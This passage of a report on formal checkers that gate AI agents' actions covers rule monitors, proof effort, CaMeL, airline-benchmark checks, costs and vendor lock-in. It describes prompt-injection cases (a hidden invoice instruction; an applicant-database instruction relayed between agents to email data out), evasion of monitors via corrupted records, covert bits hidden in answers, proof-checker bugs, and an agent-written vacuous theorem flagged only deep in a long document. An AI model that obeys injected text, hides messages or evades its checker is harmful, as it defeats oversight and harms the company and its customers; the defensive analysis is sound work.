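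The researchers therefore replaced the general rule about money with one that flags only transfers to payees who don't appear in earlier account data. This change cut false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, but it also cut the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients reduced false alarms from 7 to 5 of 46 runs, and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. The samples of harmless runs are small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

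Rules about past events depend on records that an attacker may be able to influence. In the case Kekatos and colleagues tested, tying each record more strictly to its source fixed this weakness without adding false alarms.

Records can also be false without any attacker. The researchers' program originally treated "ack" in a tool's name as short for "acknowledge", and so as a sign of approval. Because "Slack" contains the same letters, the program recorded an approval each of the 595 times an agent used a tool to add someone to Slack or remove them. The rules then flagged nothing for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection in the Slack runs from 40.3% to 63.9%.

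Even after these corrections, the word list gave the right type to only 47 of the 54 tools that the researchers had classified by hand. When they tried other ways of classifying the tools, the overall detection rate ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the false alarm rate from 26.0% to 43.9%. A company that names its own tools can avoid much of this problem by assigning each tool a type when installing it.

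### Misleading advice and subtly bad code

Some harms depend on the meaning of what an agent wrote, so even a complete and truthful record of its actions would not reveal them. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to correct the program that charges customers for late payment. The agent could correctly add the charge after 30 days, or wrongly add it after 3 days in an otherwise identical edit. In both cases, the record shows that the agent edited a file it had permission to edit. A checker that sees only this record must treat both edits the same way, so it either allows the wrong one or refuses the correct one. Sistla and colleagues accept that Tether has this limit.

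Misleading advice raises the same difficulty. If the payments agent falsely tells a clerk that it has confirmed a supplier's new bank details by telephone, and the clerk then approves the payment, the record shows an ordinary internal message and a genuine approval from an authorised person. This satisfies the rule "pay only after approval", although the clerk approved the payment because of the false statement.

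Kekatos and colleagues measured how little their rules help in such cases by replaying R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Many of the unsafe ones involve unsafe advice, misinformation or breaches of privacy. The five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. In STAC, about 29% of the attacks rely on harmful text or on how the agent handles the results of its tools. The rules can detect these attacks only if the text goes out through a risky type of action.

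A checker can examine content if someone can state exactly what the content must satisfy. For the late-payment program, the company could specify that no charge applies before day 31 and require a proof that the program complies. The faulty version would fail that check. Advice to a clerk usually has no such specification. A second language model could judge the message, and formal rules could use its verdict as an input. Sistla and colleagues suggest something like this for Tether, but any guarantee would then depend on the second model being right.

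Critics have also worried that a very capable AI might hide something harmful in an answer that passes every check, for instance by choosing among equally correct solutions. Ammann replies that the verifier can also require a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit. If *n* answers would pass, the AI has *n* + 1 options including silence, and its choice conveys at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits, which is three bits for seven acceptable answers.

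Requiring a unique answer is reasonable for some calculations but unworkable for ordinary writing. An email with 40 places where either of two words would do has 2⁴⁰ acceptable versions, about a trillion, and the choice among them can convey 40 bits. One commenter on Ammann's essay asks how much economically valuable work has answers that people can prove correct and unique. Another points out that the time the AI takes to answer could also carry information. Ammann's reply therefore offers little protection when agents write emails, reports or code in the usual way.

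### Failures in the trusted base

A proved check can still be wrong if the software that checked the proof has a bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let one command report success even though Lean's kernel had not checked a proof of the theorem in the normal way. Lean did not show its usual warning about an incomplete proof. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

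The paper also warns about a Lean feature that accepts the result of a compiled program as part of a proof. This is convenient for long calculations, but it requires trusting the whole compiler. Known compiler bugs have made it possible to prove the statement "False". In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a false one, so such a bug could also allow a "proof" that an unsafe checker is safe. One remedy is a separate program from the Lean community that checks finished proofs against a short list of accepted assumptions and rejects risky features.

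The parts around the proof can also fail. In the project that *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes, the trusted code included parsers, which translate an input file into the form a checker uses. A faulty parser could lead a checker to give a correct verdict on the wrong problem. No human had read these parsers. Independent reviewers who constructed specific counterexamples found errors in the trusted code that the agents' own tests had missed.

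Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a machine is the one described in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. Ammann answers that cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular system, and that special hardware can make tampering difficult. She accepts that people then have to trust the hardware. A company that uses a checker over the internet also has to trust the provider, because it can't inspect the machine that runs the checker.

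Omohundro's comment argues that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every weakness in a system without a proof of safety. No proof covers the trusted base, which is a reason to keep it as small as possible. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute, found that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled compromised a well-secured test network without human help. This gives designers less reason to assume that an agent can't bypass its checker.

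## What does a gatekeeper cost to build and to run?

Keeping a checker's trusted base small requires proving that most of its software is correct, which until recently took experts years. AI can now write much of the proof, so the harder part of building a gatekeeper is deciding what it should enforce. Once the gatekeeper is running, it also blocks some harmless actions, adds delay and keeps the agent from finishing some tasks.

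### Proof effort before AI

The usual yardstick is seL4, the microkernel that confined the attackers on the HACMS quadcopter. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, gives figures for the first complete proof in 2009. The proof took 200,000 lines to cover 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The whole project took about 25 person-years, more than twice the eleven given earlier for the proof alone, because it included design, programming, and new tools and libraries. The group thought it could repeat the work in less than ten person-years. Verifying the C code also uncovered 144 bugs, after testing and student projects had found 16.

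Changing the kernel also took a lot of work. Klein et al. (2014) report that when the developers redesigned the scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next, proving the new version correct took nine person-months. Some faster code had not yet been proved correct. The verified routine for passing a message between programs took 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the best unverified version.

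But the first proof made later ones much less work. The team had proved that the C code matched a shorter, more abstract description of the kernel, so it could prove further properties of the description and carry them over to the code. Proving two security properties, including that programs cannot change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months. Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, and Klein et al. estimate that proving it directly about the code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

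A payment checker is much simpler than an operating-system kernel. The proof about the payment counter in the first section took one paragraph. The seL4 figures are more relevant to the software the checker runs on. A company that didn't want to trust an ordinary operating system would have to verify that software too, or buy it already verified.

### Proofs written by AI

As recently as March 2026, AI models struggled with proofs of this kind. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two reasoning models that attempted a typical theorem from the seL4 project. Both identified the theorem's source, but neither could correctly use the specialised command that the proof required.

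By the autumn, AI agents had written most of a proof about a whole kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports that verifying xv6, the teaching kernel from the previous section, took 102 days, including building the framework. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of definitions and proofs. If the two MIT researchers who directed the agents worked on nothing else, they spent about seven person-months on the project.

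The comparison with seL4 is inexact. The xv6 proof reaches the machine code and covers several processors running at once, but it doesn't rule out data leaks between programs, as the seL4 team's proof does. Upkeep also seems to take much less work. Whenever the researchers changed the xv6 code, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

### Writing and reviewing the specification

In the xv6 project, the agents were good at proving a clearly stated claim but poor at choosing the concepts in which to state it. Their specifications for the file system described individual blocks of data on the disk, and became so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made them describe files and directories instead. Several other tasks ran for days without getting any closer to a proof. The researchers concluded that they hadn't fully understood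 what they were asking for, and had to discard the work and start again with a more precise goal. Three of these tasks took three attempts.

One finished theorem was supposed to show that the file system survives a power failure. It turned out to be worthless because it assumed that the computer always restarts with a fresh copy of the original disk, which ruled out any damage from the failure. An agent had recorded the problem in a long project document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it near the end of the project, when they asked whether all the work was complete.

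A proof checker has already checked all 1.27 million lines, so a reader doesn't have to. But the reader still has to trust the 4,627 lines of definitions behind the main theorem, which states what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands. These include the researchers' description of the memory and devices, but not the published model of the processor, which adds another 21,000 lines. The 4,627 lines are less than half a per cent of what the agents wrote, but about 70% as long as the kernel's code.

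*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that specifications are now the main bottleneck, because only the user can confirm that one is right. If a user asks for a program that removes duplicates, the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could become 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, and a prover can verify a program for either reading. The accounts department's rule "never pay the same invoice twice" could be ambiguous too. If a supplier lets the company pay a £6,000 invoice in two instalments, one reading blocks the second instalment and another allows it.

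Examples can reveal some of these mistakes. A good specification should accept every correct example result and reject deliberately altered ones. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Experts had rated it as strong, but it accepted an empty answer even when the lists shared elements. Across the evaluation, automated tests found three specifications that the experts had rated wrongly and two that contradicted themselves.

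Examples also make it easier to consult the user. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, looks for an input for which their results differ, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. For the invoice rule, such a system could show the accounts department the second £3,000 payment and ask whether to allow it.

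AI can also write the specification, but measured results are mixed. Lahiri reports that AI-written conditions on a program's results caught one in eight real bugs in a large collection of Java programs. That work dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

In a more recent test, *Think Before You Act* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn customer-service rules into yes-or-no questions about each action. Of 101 incorrect actions in a labelled sample, 42 passed every question. The questions covered the company's rules but not what the customer had asked for, so an agent could follow every rule and still book the wrong flight.

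Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had more success in *POLICYGUIDE*. They used GPT 5.4 to convert the rules for three customer-service areas into step-by-step workflows, checked the workflows by hand against the original documents, and used them without edits. The check still required people who understood the rules. Some of ARIA's tooling work is meant to make this kind of review easier.

### Reviewing false blocks

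Suppose the company's agent completes 10,000 runs a day, of which one is harmful, and the checker always stops the harmful one. If it also stops 5% of the harmless runs, that makes

9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500

false blocks. If a person reviews every blocked run, the company needs about 500 reviews to find one attack. At five minutes each, this takes 42 hours, or more than five people working full time.

| False-block rate | Harmless runs blocked per day | Attacks as a share of blocked runs | Review time per day |
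|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.2% | 42 hours |
| 0.5% | 50 | 2% | 4 hours |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% | 10 minutes |

Cutting the false-block rate to a tenth cuts the review work to about a tenth. For half of the blocked runs to be real attacks, the false-block rate must fall to one in 10,000, the same as the rate of attacks. Attacks may also be rarer. With one every ten days, the company would need about 5,000 reviews per attack at a 5% false-block rate and 500 at 0.5%.

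These rates are realistic. Tether's false-block rates of 2.3% and 5.0% would mean 230 and 500 reviews a day. The general rules that flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs would produce about 2,900.

Whether the reviews are worthwhile depends on what an attack would cost. If a reviewer costs £30 an hour, the company spends about £1,250 a day at the 5% rate and £130 at the 0.5% rate. Either is cheap compared with a £50,000 theft, but the higher figure is hard to justify if the typical loss is a few hundred pounds. The reviews also prevent a loss only if the reviewer recognises the attack, and someone who has just approved several hundred harmless payments in a row may well approve the next one too.

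A company can lower the false-block rate by improving its rules or giving the checker better information. Loosening the rules also lowers it, but may let attacks through. The impossibility theorem shows that some false blocks can be unavoidable when the specification limits the probability of harm instead of forbidding harm outright. The company can also reduce the reviews without reducing the blocks by letting the agent try again. If the agent found an acceptable alternative in four out of five blocked runs, people would review about 100 runs a day instead of 500.

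### Separating instructions from data

Some protections restrict how an agent works from the start, so it may fail at tasks even when nothing is blocked. One example is CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection that uses two language models, as described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). The first model sees only trusted text, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program that sets out which tools to call. The second reads untrusted material, such as emails, but can't call tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and can check each tool call against a set of rules.

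For an invoice, the program might read the file, use the second model to extract the amount and account number, and submit the payment. A hidden instruction in the invoice to email the supplier list to a stranger would have no effect because the program has no step for sending email. But the hidden text could still make the second model return the attacker's account number, so the company also needs a rule about which accounts the agent may pay.

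The drawback is that the first model must plan everything before it sees any data. If the invoice mentions an earlier credit note, an ordinary agent can look it up, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the model writes the program without seeing any of that output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a main agent delegates parts of professional tasks to four specialised ones. Across 112 tasks and five models, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The researchers had not switched on any rules about data, so these losses come from the separation alone.

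They also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. In one test, a user asked the main agent to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The main agent handled the summary as untrusted data, but then included it in its written instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole text as a trusted request and sent the email.

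The multi-CaMeL extension sends instructions and data between agents separately. It lowers task success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average across models 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Without protection, the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 but zero for GPT-5.5, so a company that added the protection to GPT-5.5 would lose some completed tasks and gain nothing that this benchmark can measure. It might still want the guarantee, because attackers who adapted their methods to a model had some success against every frontier model in a large earlier test.

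### When simple checks raise task success

A checker can also help an agent finish its work by stopping it from making a mistake it can't undo. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The booking tools carry out any properly formatted request, even one that the airline's rules forbid. If the agent cancels a ticket that isn't eligible, the tool reports success. In 78% of the failures by an agent running OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, the final booking data was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

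The researchers wrote four short checks in ordinary code. Before the agent changes anything, the checks compare the request with the airline's database and refuse it if it breaks a rule. With these checks, the agent's success rate over 250 runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. When the researchers repeated the test with 750 new runs, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. OpenAI's stronger model gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

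The four checks were not equally good. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task:

| What the check required | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| The agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| The baggage change follows the allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 (100%) |

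The cancellation check accounted for almost all of the improvement. In a test with these four checks and a fifth, removing any check except the cancellation check slightly raised the success rate. The baggage check was wrong 95% of the time, even though people had written it from a clear set of rules. A company should therefore measure how often each of its rules is right, whoever wrote it.

The cancellation check was especially useful when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the check handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without it did so at most once in 16. The lie could not affect the check, which used only information from the database.

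In other settings, the checks did not help. The tools for the benchmark's retail tasks already refuse forbidden requests, so a second check adds little. On eight of these tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, mostly because a bug in one check blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. In a general test of tool use, a check that the requested tool existed never had to refuse anything. Even on the airline tasks, a refusal did not always lead to success. In one, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. With gpt-5.2, the agent did worse than before on three tasks where the checks intervened.

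Reddy and colleagues also wrote and tested the checks on the same 50 tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on new tasks. The payments agent resembles the airline agent if the bank's interface accepts any correctly formatted payment. If the accounting software already rejects unknown suppliers, checking for them again would add little.

### Feedback instead of refusal

Each refusal in the airline study came with a reason, which may have helped the agent find a permitted alternative. Two later systems also tell the agent what to do next.

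Kang and colleagues built PolicyGuide for procedures where the order of steps matters. A telephone company's support agent, for example, has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which setting to change, and then confirm that the change worked. A checker that examines only the agent's tool calls may have nothing to examine, because the customer makes the change. PolicyGuide therefore uses a second language model to follow the conversation through a workflow. Before the agent answers each message, the second model finds the first missing step and prompts the agent to complete it.

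*Think Before You Act* presents JevAct, which checks an agent's action just before it happens. Code checks facts in the records, such as dates and amounts. A small model then answers prepared yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to the change. If JevAct finds a problem, it discards the action and reports the problem to the agent. On the telephone tasks, it also checks whether the agent is giving up too early.

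The table shows how often agents completed a τ²-bench task in every one of several attempts, four for PolicyGuide and three for JevAct.

| System | Agent's model | Tasks | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuide | GPT 5.4 | Airline | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| PolicyGuide | GPT 5.4 | Retail | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| PolicyGuide | GPT 5.4 | Telephone support | 19.3% | 61.4% |
| JevAct | Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 72.0% | 76.0% |
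| JevAct | Claude Opus 4.6 | Telephone support | 39.5% | 80.7% |
| JevAct | Claude Opus 5.5 | Telephone support | 74.6% | 82.5% |
| JevAct | gpt-oss-20b | Airline | 48.0% | 44.0% |

The gains were largest in telephone support, where the procedures are longest. An older checker that examined only the agent's database changes raised GPT 5.4's result there from 19.3% to just 20.2%. The improvement in retail was too small to rule out chance.

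PolicyGuide's benefit came at least partly from its second model. When Kang and colleagues removed that model and put the same workflow in the agent's prompt, the success rate on a smaller set of telephone tasks was 32.5%, compared with 67.5% for the full system. In retail, the agent did worse with the workflow in its prompt than with no workflow.

The evidence for JevAct is less clear. In a single round of airline tasks with GPT-4.1, success was 50% without JevAct, 68% with its code checks alone, and 72% with the full system. Flagging every change once, whether or not anything was wrong, gave no improvement, but making gpt-oss-120b reconsider every change worked as well as the real checks. The gain in telephone support also disappeared when a different language model played the customer. On airline tasks, the researchers switched off the check for giving up too early because it had flagged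 26% of the cases in which an agent was right to end its attempt or pass the customer to a person.

Neither system guarantees that it will block every forbidden action. PolicyGuide stops the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but lets the change through if the agent immediately tries again. JevAct lets the agent revise a database change twice, then carries out its next proposal without checking it. This prevents endless loops like the one in the airline study, but it would be unacceptable for large payments. The company could instead give the agent the same feedback, keep refusing, and send the run to a person after the second failed attempt.

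### Delay and computing costs

Checks written in ordinary code cost almost nothing to run. The checks that Reddy and colleagues tested only read a database and apply a few rules, without calling a language model.

Using a second model can be much more expensive. PolicyGuide calls its second model between 7 and 12 times per task on average, and each call produces more than 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. This adds $0.34 to $0.56 per task, or $3,400 to $5,600 a day at 10,000 tasks a day. Tasks also take about five and a half times as long. In retail, the average rose from 35 to 194 seconds. A customer waiting in a chat would notice that delay, though an accounts department that sends its payments in the evening hardly would.

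JevAct is far cheaper because its small model only returns probabilities for fixed answers and writes no text. The researchers estimate that this model costs at most $0.0017 per airline task, or $17 for 10,000 runs. Using GPT-4.1 or Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer the same questions would cost between $127 and $231 for the same number of runs. The agents did about equally well whichever model answered. The cost figures leave out the agent's extra attempts.

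CaMeL also increases computing costs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured its token use on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent.

To save money, a company could check every payment with code and call a second model only when a rule depends on the correspondence, for instance to decide whether the goods have arrived. If one run in ten called the second model, a verifier as expensive as PolicyGuide would cost between $340 and $560 a day.

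## Does wrapping a model reduce lock-in or add to it?

A company that spends months writing and testing rules for its payments agent will want those rules to outlast the model. Casey and colleagues estimate that suppliers replace models about once a year. Wrapping a model (putting a checker around it) makes the company less dependent on any one model if the same checker works with the next. The company becomes more dependent if it has to rebuild the checker every time, or if it uses the checker as an excuse to keep a poor model.

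### How often organisations switch

Companies often upgrade to a newer model, but they seldom change provider. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had kept their existing model, and 11% had moved to another provider. Upgrades can be quick. Within a month of Claude 4's release, the share of Anthropic's users on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 83% to 16%. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, which summarises a workshop for economists, also reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from a rival developer's users.

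Other surveys give higher figures. Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, reports that 55% of chief information officers have switched language models at least once, mainly to save money. If 11% of companies changed provider each year, only about 30% would have switched within three years, so the two surveys probably covered different people or measured different things. Dataiku's figure may include moves between two models from one provider.

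Many companies also underestimate how hard it is to change AI vendor. Zapier, which sells software for connecting AI tools from different vendors, surveyed 542 executives at large US companies. Of these, 89% believed they could switch within about a month, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. Two-thirds had tried to move between AI platforms, and 58% of those said the attempt had failed or taken far more effort than expected. Zapier benefits from worry about lock-in, but the gap between expectation and experience is large.

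Price alone seldom persuades companies to switch models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to models from many providers. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose weights are not public, handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens. Open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. The paper treats this as a sign of switching costs, but OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers may have wanted the better models. Some companies do switch for the price. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

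More often, companies add new models and keep the old ones. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the monitoring company Datadog, draws on usage records from more than a thousand of its customers. More than 70% of them used at least three models. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was still the most common model in the requests that Datadog examined. a16z, another venture-capital firm, found that companies keep older OpenAI models because they adopted them early and the models still "work well enough".

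*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that JPMorgan built its internal AI portal, which serves over 200,000 employees, to work with models from several outside suppliers. Its chief data and analytics officer said the bank did not want "to be beholden to any one model provider". Goldman Sachs designed its assistant to run on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta for the same reason.

### What carries over to the next model

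A checker at the action boundary examines what a model proposes to do, so it doesn't need the model's weights, retraining or the developer's consent. A company that rents its model over the internet can add one by itself. Heck and colleagues contrast shields, which are independent of the policy they check, with methods that train a policy and its safety certificate together, which need a new certificate for each new policy.

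*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that this independence lets a company reuse a world model and a specification when it changes AI models, and so spread their cost over many years. Ammann argues that this also weakens the incentive to evade safety measures. The claim remains untested for power grids and supply chains because ARIA cancelled the second phase of applications that might have tested it.

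The saving depends on how much of the checker the company really can reuse. If the checker costs *F* to build and *a* to adapt to each model, its average cost over *n* models is

*F*/*n* + *a*.

Suppose the payments checker costs £120,000 to build and £10,000 to retest with each new model. Without it, the company would spend £50,000 testing each new model's behaviour. Both approaches cost £150,000 after three models, and the checker is cheaper after that. But if each new model also forces the company to rewrite many of the rules, raising the checker's cost per model to £40,000, the company doesn't break even until the twelfth model. At one model a year, that takes twelve years instead of three. The comparison leaves out the value of the guarantee, which testing alone can't provide.

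A company that runs several models at once can recover the cost of a checker sooner if the models share tools. For example, three agents that submit payments could use one checker, but it would not help an agent that writes marketing copy.

Moving rules out of the prompt should make switching easier too. Datadog found that 69% of the text its customers sent to models was system prompts, the standing instructions that include rules and guidance on tools. A company that switches models has to test each of these instructions again, because the new model may follow them differently, but a payment limit enforced by a checker stays the same.

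The checker can also help a company choose its next model. The company can give a candidate last month's invoices, with the bank disconnected, and pass the payments it proposes to the checker. If the current model proposed 12 forbidden payments and the candidate proposes 3, that is useful evidence in the candidate's favor. But a candidate that proposed no payments would pass every check, so the company also needs to test whether the model does its work.

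Such tests can save a lot of time. *Prompt Migration* reports that Tursio's first change of model took a couple of months, and that a structured method cut this to a couple of weeks. In this method, the developers run a fixed set of tests on the new model, revise the prompts for the tasks that failed, and repeat until every test passes. They then try the new version on current work and add any failure to the tests. At Verint, three people graded 146 answers by hand to check how far the team could trust its automatic scoring. Casey and colleagues point out that the team can reuse these grades for later models. The company owns the tests and grades, as it does the checker's rules, so it keeps them when a supplier retires a model.

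### Changing the model under a fixed checker

A proof that the checker never approves a payment above £5,000 holds for any model. But the number of attacks the checker stops and the amount of harmless work it blocks depend on what the model tries to do.

Kekatos and colleagues measured this variation by applying the same five general rules to recorded AgentDojo runs of 22 models with no other defence. The rules flagged runs in the recordings but did not block attacks in live use. Depending on the model, they flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of the successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of the harmless runs. The GPT-4o figures given earlier, 70.1% and 29.3%, fall within these ranges.

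A company with 10,000 harmless runs a day could see the number blocked go from 1,670 to 3,480 after changing models, even if it kept the same rules. The share of successful attacks that the rules missed ranged from 8.3% to 51.6%.

Some of the variation in false blocks may be chance. The GPT-4o figure comes from 123 harmless runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%, almost as wide as the range across all 22 models.

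Detection probably varies between models because different kinds of attack succeed against each model. With GPT-4o, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks in banking but only 16.5% in travel. If these rates held for every model, the rules would flag about 81% of successful attacks on a model that suffered 80 in banking and 20 in travel, but only about 33% if those numbers were reversed.

A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm. If 100 attacks succeed against the first model and the rules flag 81, they miss 19. If only 10 succeed against a more resistant model and the rules flag 3, they miss 7. A company that compared only the detection rates, 81% and 30%, would wrongly choose the first model, where more attacks go undetected.

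More precise rules can still improve results across models, not just on GPT-4o. Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 harmless banking runs from 28 collections of recordings, which covered different models and in some cases other defences. Their rule about unknown payees cleared 75 runs that the general payment rule had flagged. It could not add false alarms, because it flags a payment only if the general rule does too.

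A better model can also make a checker less valuable. In the JevAct telephone tests from the previous section, upgrading from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 gave most of the benefit of wrapping the older model, and doing both added little more. But those tests measured completed work, so they are weak evidence of whether a model would obey a forged invoice.

A company that changes models can keep its proof but has to measure the attack and false-block rates again. It would also have to rebuild any shield based on records of the old model's choices.

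### What wrapping leaves unchanged

A checker is most useful where every important effect passes through a narrow interface that people can describe, as with the payments agent, where each payment consists of a few fields. It is less useful for chat, which has no such interface because the text itself can cause harm.

Individual chat users, for whom a gatekeeper is hardest to build, may not need much help with switching. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 fairly technical users and found that 82.4% used two or more models. However, *The Reaction of Financial Markets* lists conversation history, and the personalisation based on it, among the things that don't move easily between providers. A checker on tool calls doesn't make either more portable.

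Another difficulty with open-ended agents is that the company has to guard every route their tools open to the outside world. With enough tools, the project begins to resemble the HACMS retrofit.

Wrapping a model also leaves its judgement unchanged. Suppose the payments agent always pays suppliers on the day their invoices arrive, although most of them allow 30 days. Every payment is genuine and permitted, but the company runs short of cash. It could add a rule against early payments, but it would then have to define exceptions, such as paying early to earn a discount. If it keeps adding such rules, it ends up writing a second payments system to correct the first.

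A checker also doesn't change the supplier's terms. Kim reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but as little as two weeks for previews, and that Anthropic promises at least 60 days. The customer can't keep an old copy of a rented model, as it could with ordinary software, so after the shutdown the checker would still run but have nothing to check.

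Many developers miss the deadline. Kim estimates that 82% of the projects' moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Not all of these projects had broken down. People who classified a sample counted 40% of the late moves as repairs and 45% as planned changes. Longer notice seems to help. Of the moves away from retired Anthropic models, 89% were late, compared with 13% of those away from OpenAI's Assistants API, which closed after a year's notice. Developers leaving that API had to rewrite code instead of changing a model's name, which may also have encouraged them to plan ahead.

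Software layers that let an application send requests to different models through one interface did not solve this problem. These layers sit in front of the model, while a gatekeeper checks its output. Kim found that only 3% of the moves were in code that already had such a layer, and 70% of those were late, compared with 72% of the moves in code without one. Kim concludes that a layer makes the change smaller, but the median number of lines added was 20 in projects with a layer and 8 in projects without one, perhaps because the projects with layers were more complicated to begin with.

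Withdrawal can also go unnoticed. In about 8% of the genuine moves that Kim's coders examined, the application hid the failure. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If the payments agent silently stopped proposing payments, a checker that looks only for forbidden payments would report nothing wrong. The company would need a separate alarm for invoices that stay unpaid.

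### Dependence on the checker

A company can also become locked into its checker, because it may have invested heavily in rules that it would have to rewrite for another seller's product. Suppose the rules refer to a tool called "submit payment", fields in the current accounting software and login tokens from one cloud provider. If the company changes its accounting software, it has to revise the rules even if it keeps the model.

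Amazon's use of an open language removes only part of this dependence. Cedar and Dogwood are open source, so a customer can read the rules and run them elsewhere. But the gateway that holds the tool calls is Amazon's, and a new host would have to supply the same facts about users and requests. Moving from Cedar to Dogwood is also easier than moving back, because Cedar can't express rules about an agent's earlier actions.

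Kekatos and colleagues complain that developers usually write an agent's safety rules afresh for each application, in code that is hard to audit or reuse. They propose stating each rule once in temporal logic so that any suitable monitor can enforce it. Four monitors gave identical results on the STAC attacks, so a company with rules written this way could switch monitors. But fewer monitors support more complicated rules. DejaVu, one of the four, needs an extension to handle time limits such as "within the past 24 hours".

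Their rules also refer to types of action, such as sending data out, rather than to particular tools. A company that changes its tools can keep these rules and update only the list that assigns each tool to a type. Rules fitted closely to one setting are harder to reuse elsewhere. ActGov's AgentDojo rules, for example, kept an agent from finishing most of its ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, so a company would probably have to rewrite them.

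The verified kernel seL4 is a well-documented case of a security layer that took a lot of work to change. Repairing proofs now takes much less work with AI, as the xv6 project showed, but people still have to meet to decide whether a payment limit remains sensible.

Rule sets also tend to grow. In a language like Cedar, adding a prohibition can never allow a new payment, but removing one might. An employee who deletes a rule risks being blamed for a theft, while one who keeps a useless rule causes only some extra false blocks. Bad rules, like the baggage check in the airline study, can therefore survive for a long time unless somebody measures their effects. Tools like Cedar Analysis make it safer to delete a rule.

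Open tools reduce dependence on one seller. ARIA is making its toolkit for specifications and proofs open source, so a company could hire someone other than the original seller to maintain a checker built with it. The company would still need people who understand its rules.

### The pressure to replace an unsafe model

A more serious worry is that if a checker stops the most visible accidents, managers may no longer see a reason to pay for a safer model, and the harms that the checker's rules don't cover will continue.

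This is conjecture so far. Kim's study and the surveys by Menlo Ventures, Zapier and Dataiku did not compare organisations with and without a safety checker. a16z observed that companies keep models that "work well enough", which is consistent with the worry, since a checker could make an unsafe model look good enough. But those companies were choosing between ordinary versions of OpenAI's models, and nothing suggests that a checker influenced them.

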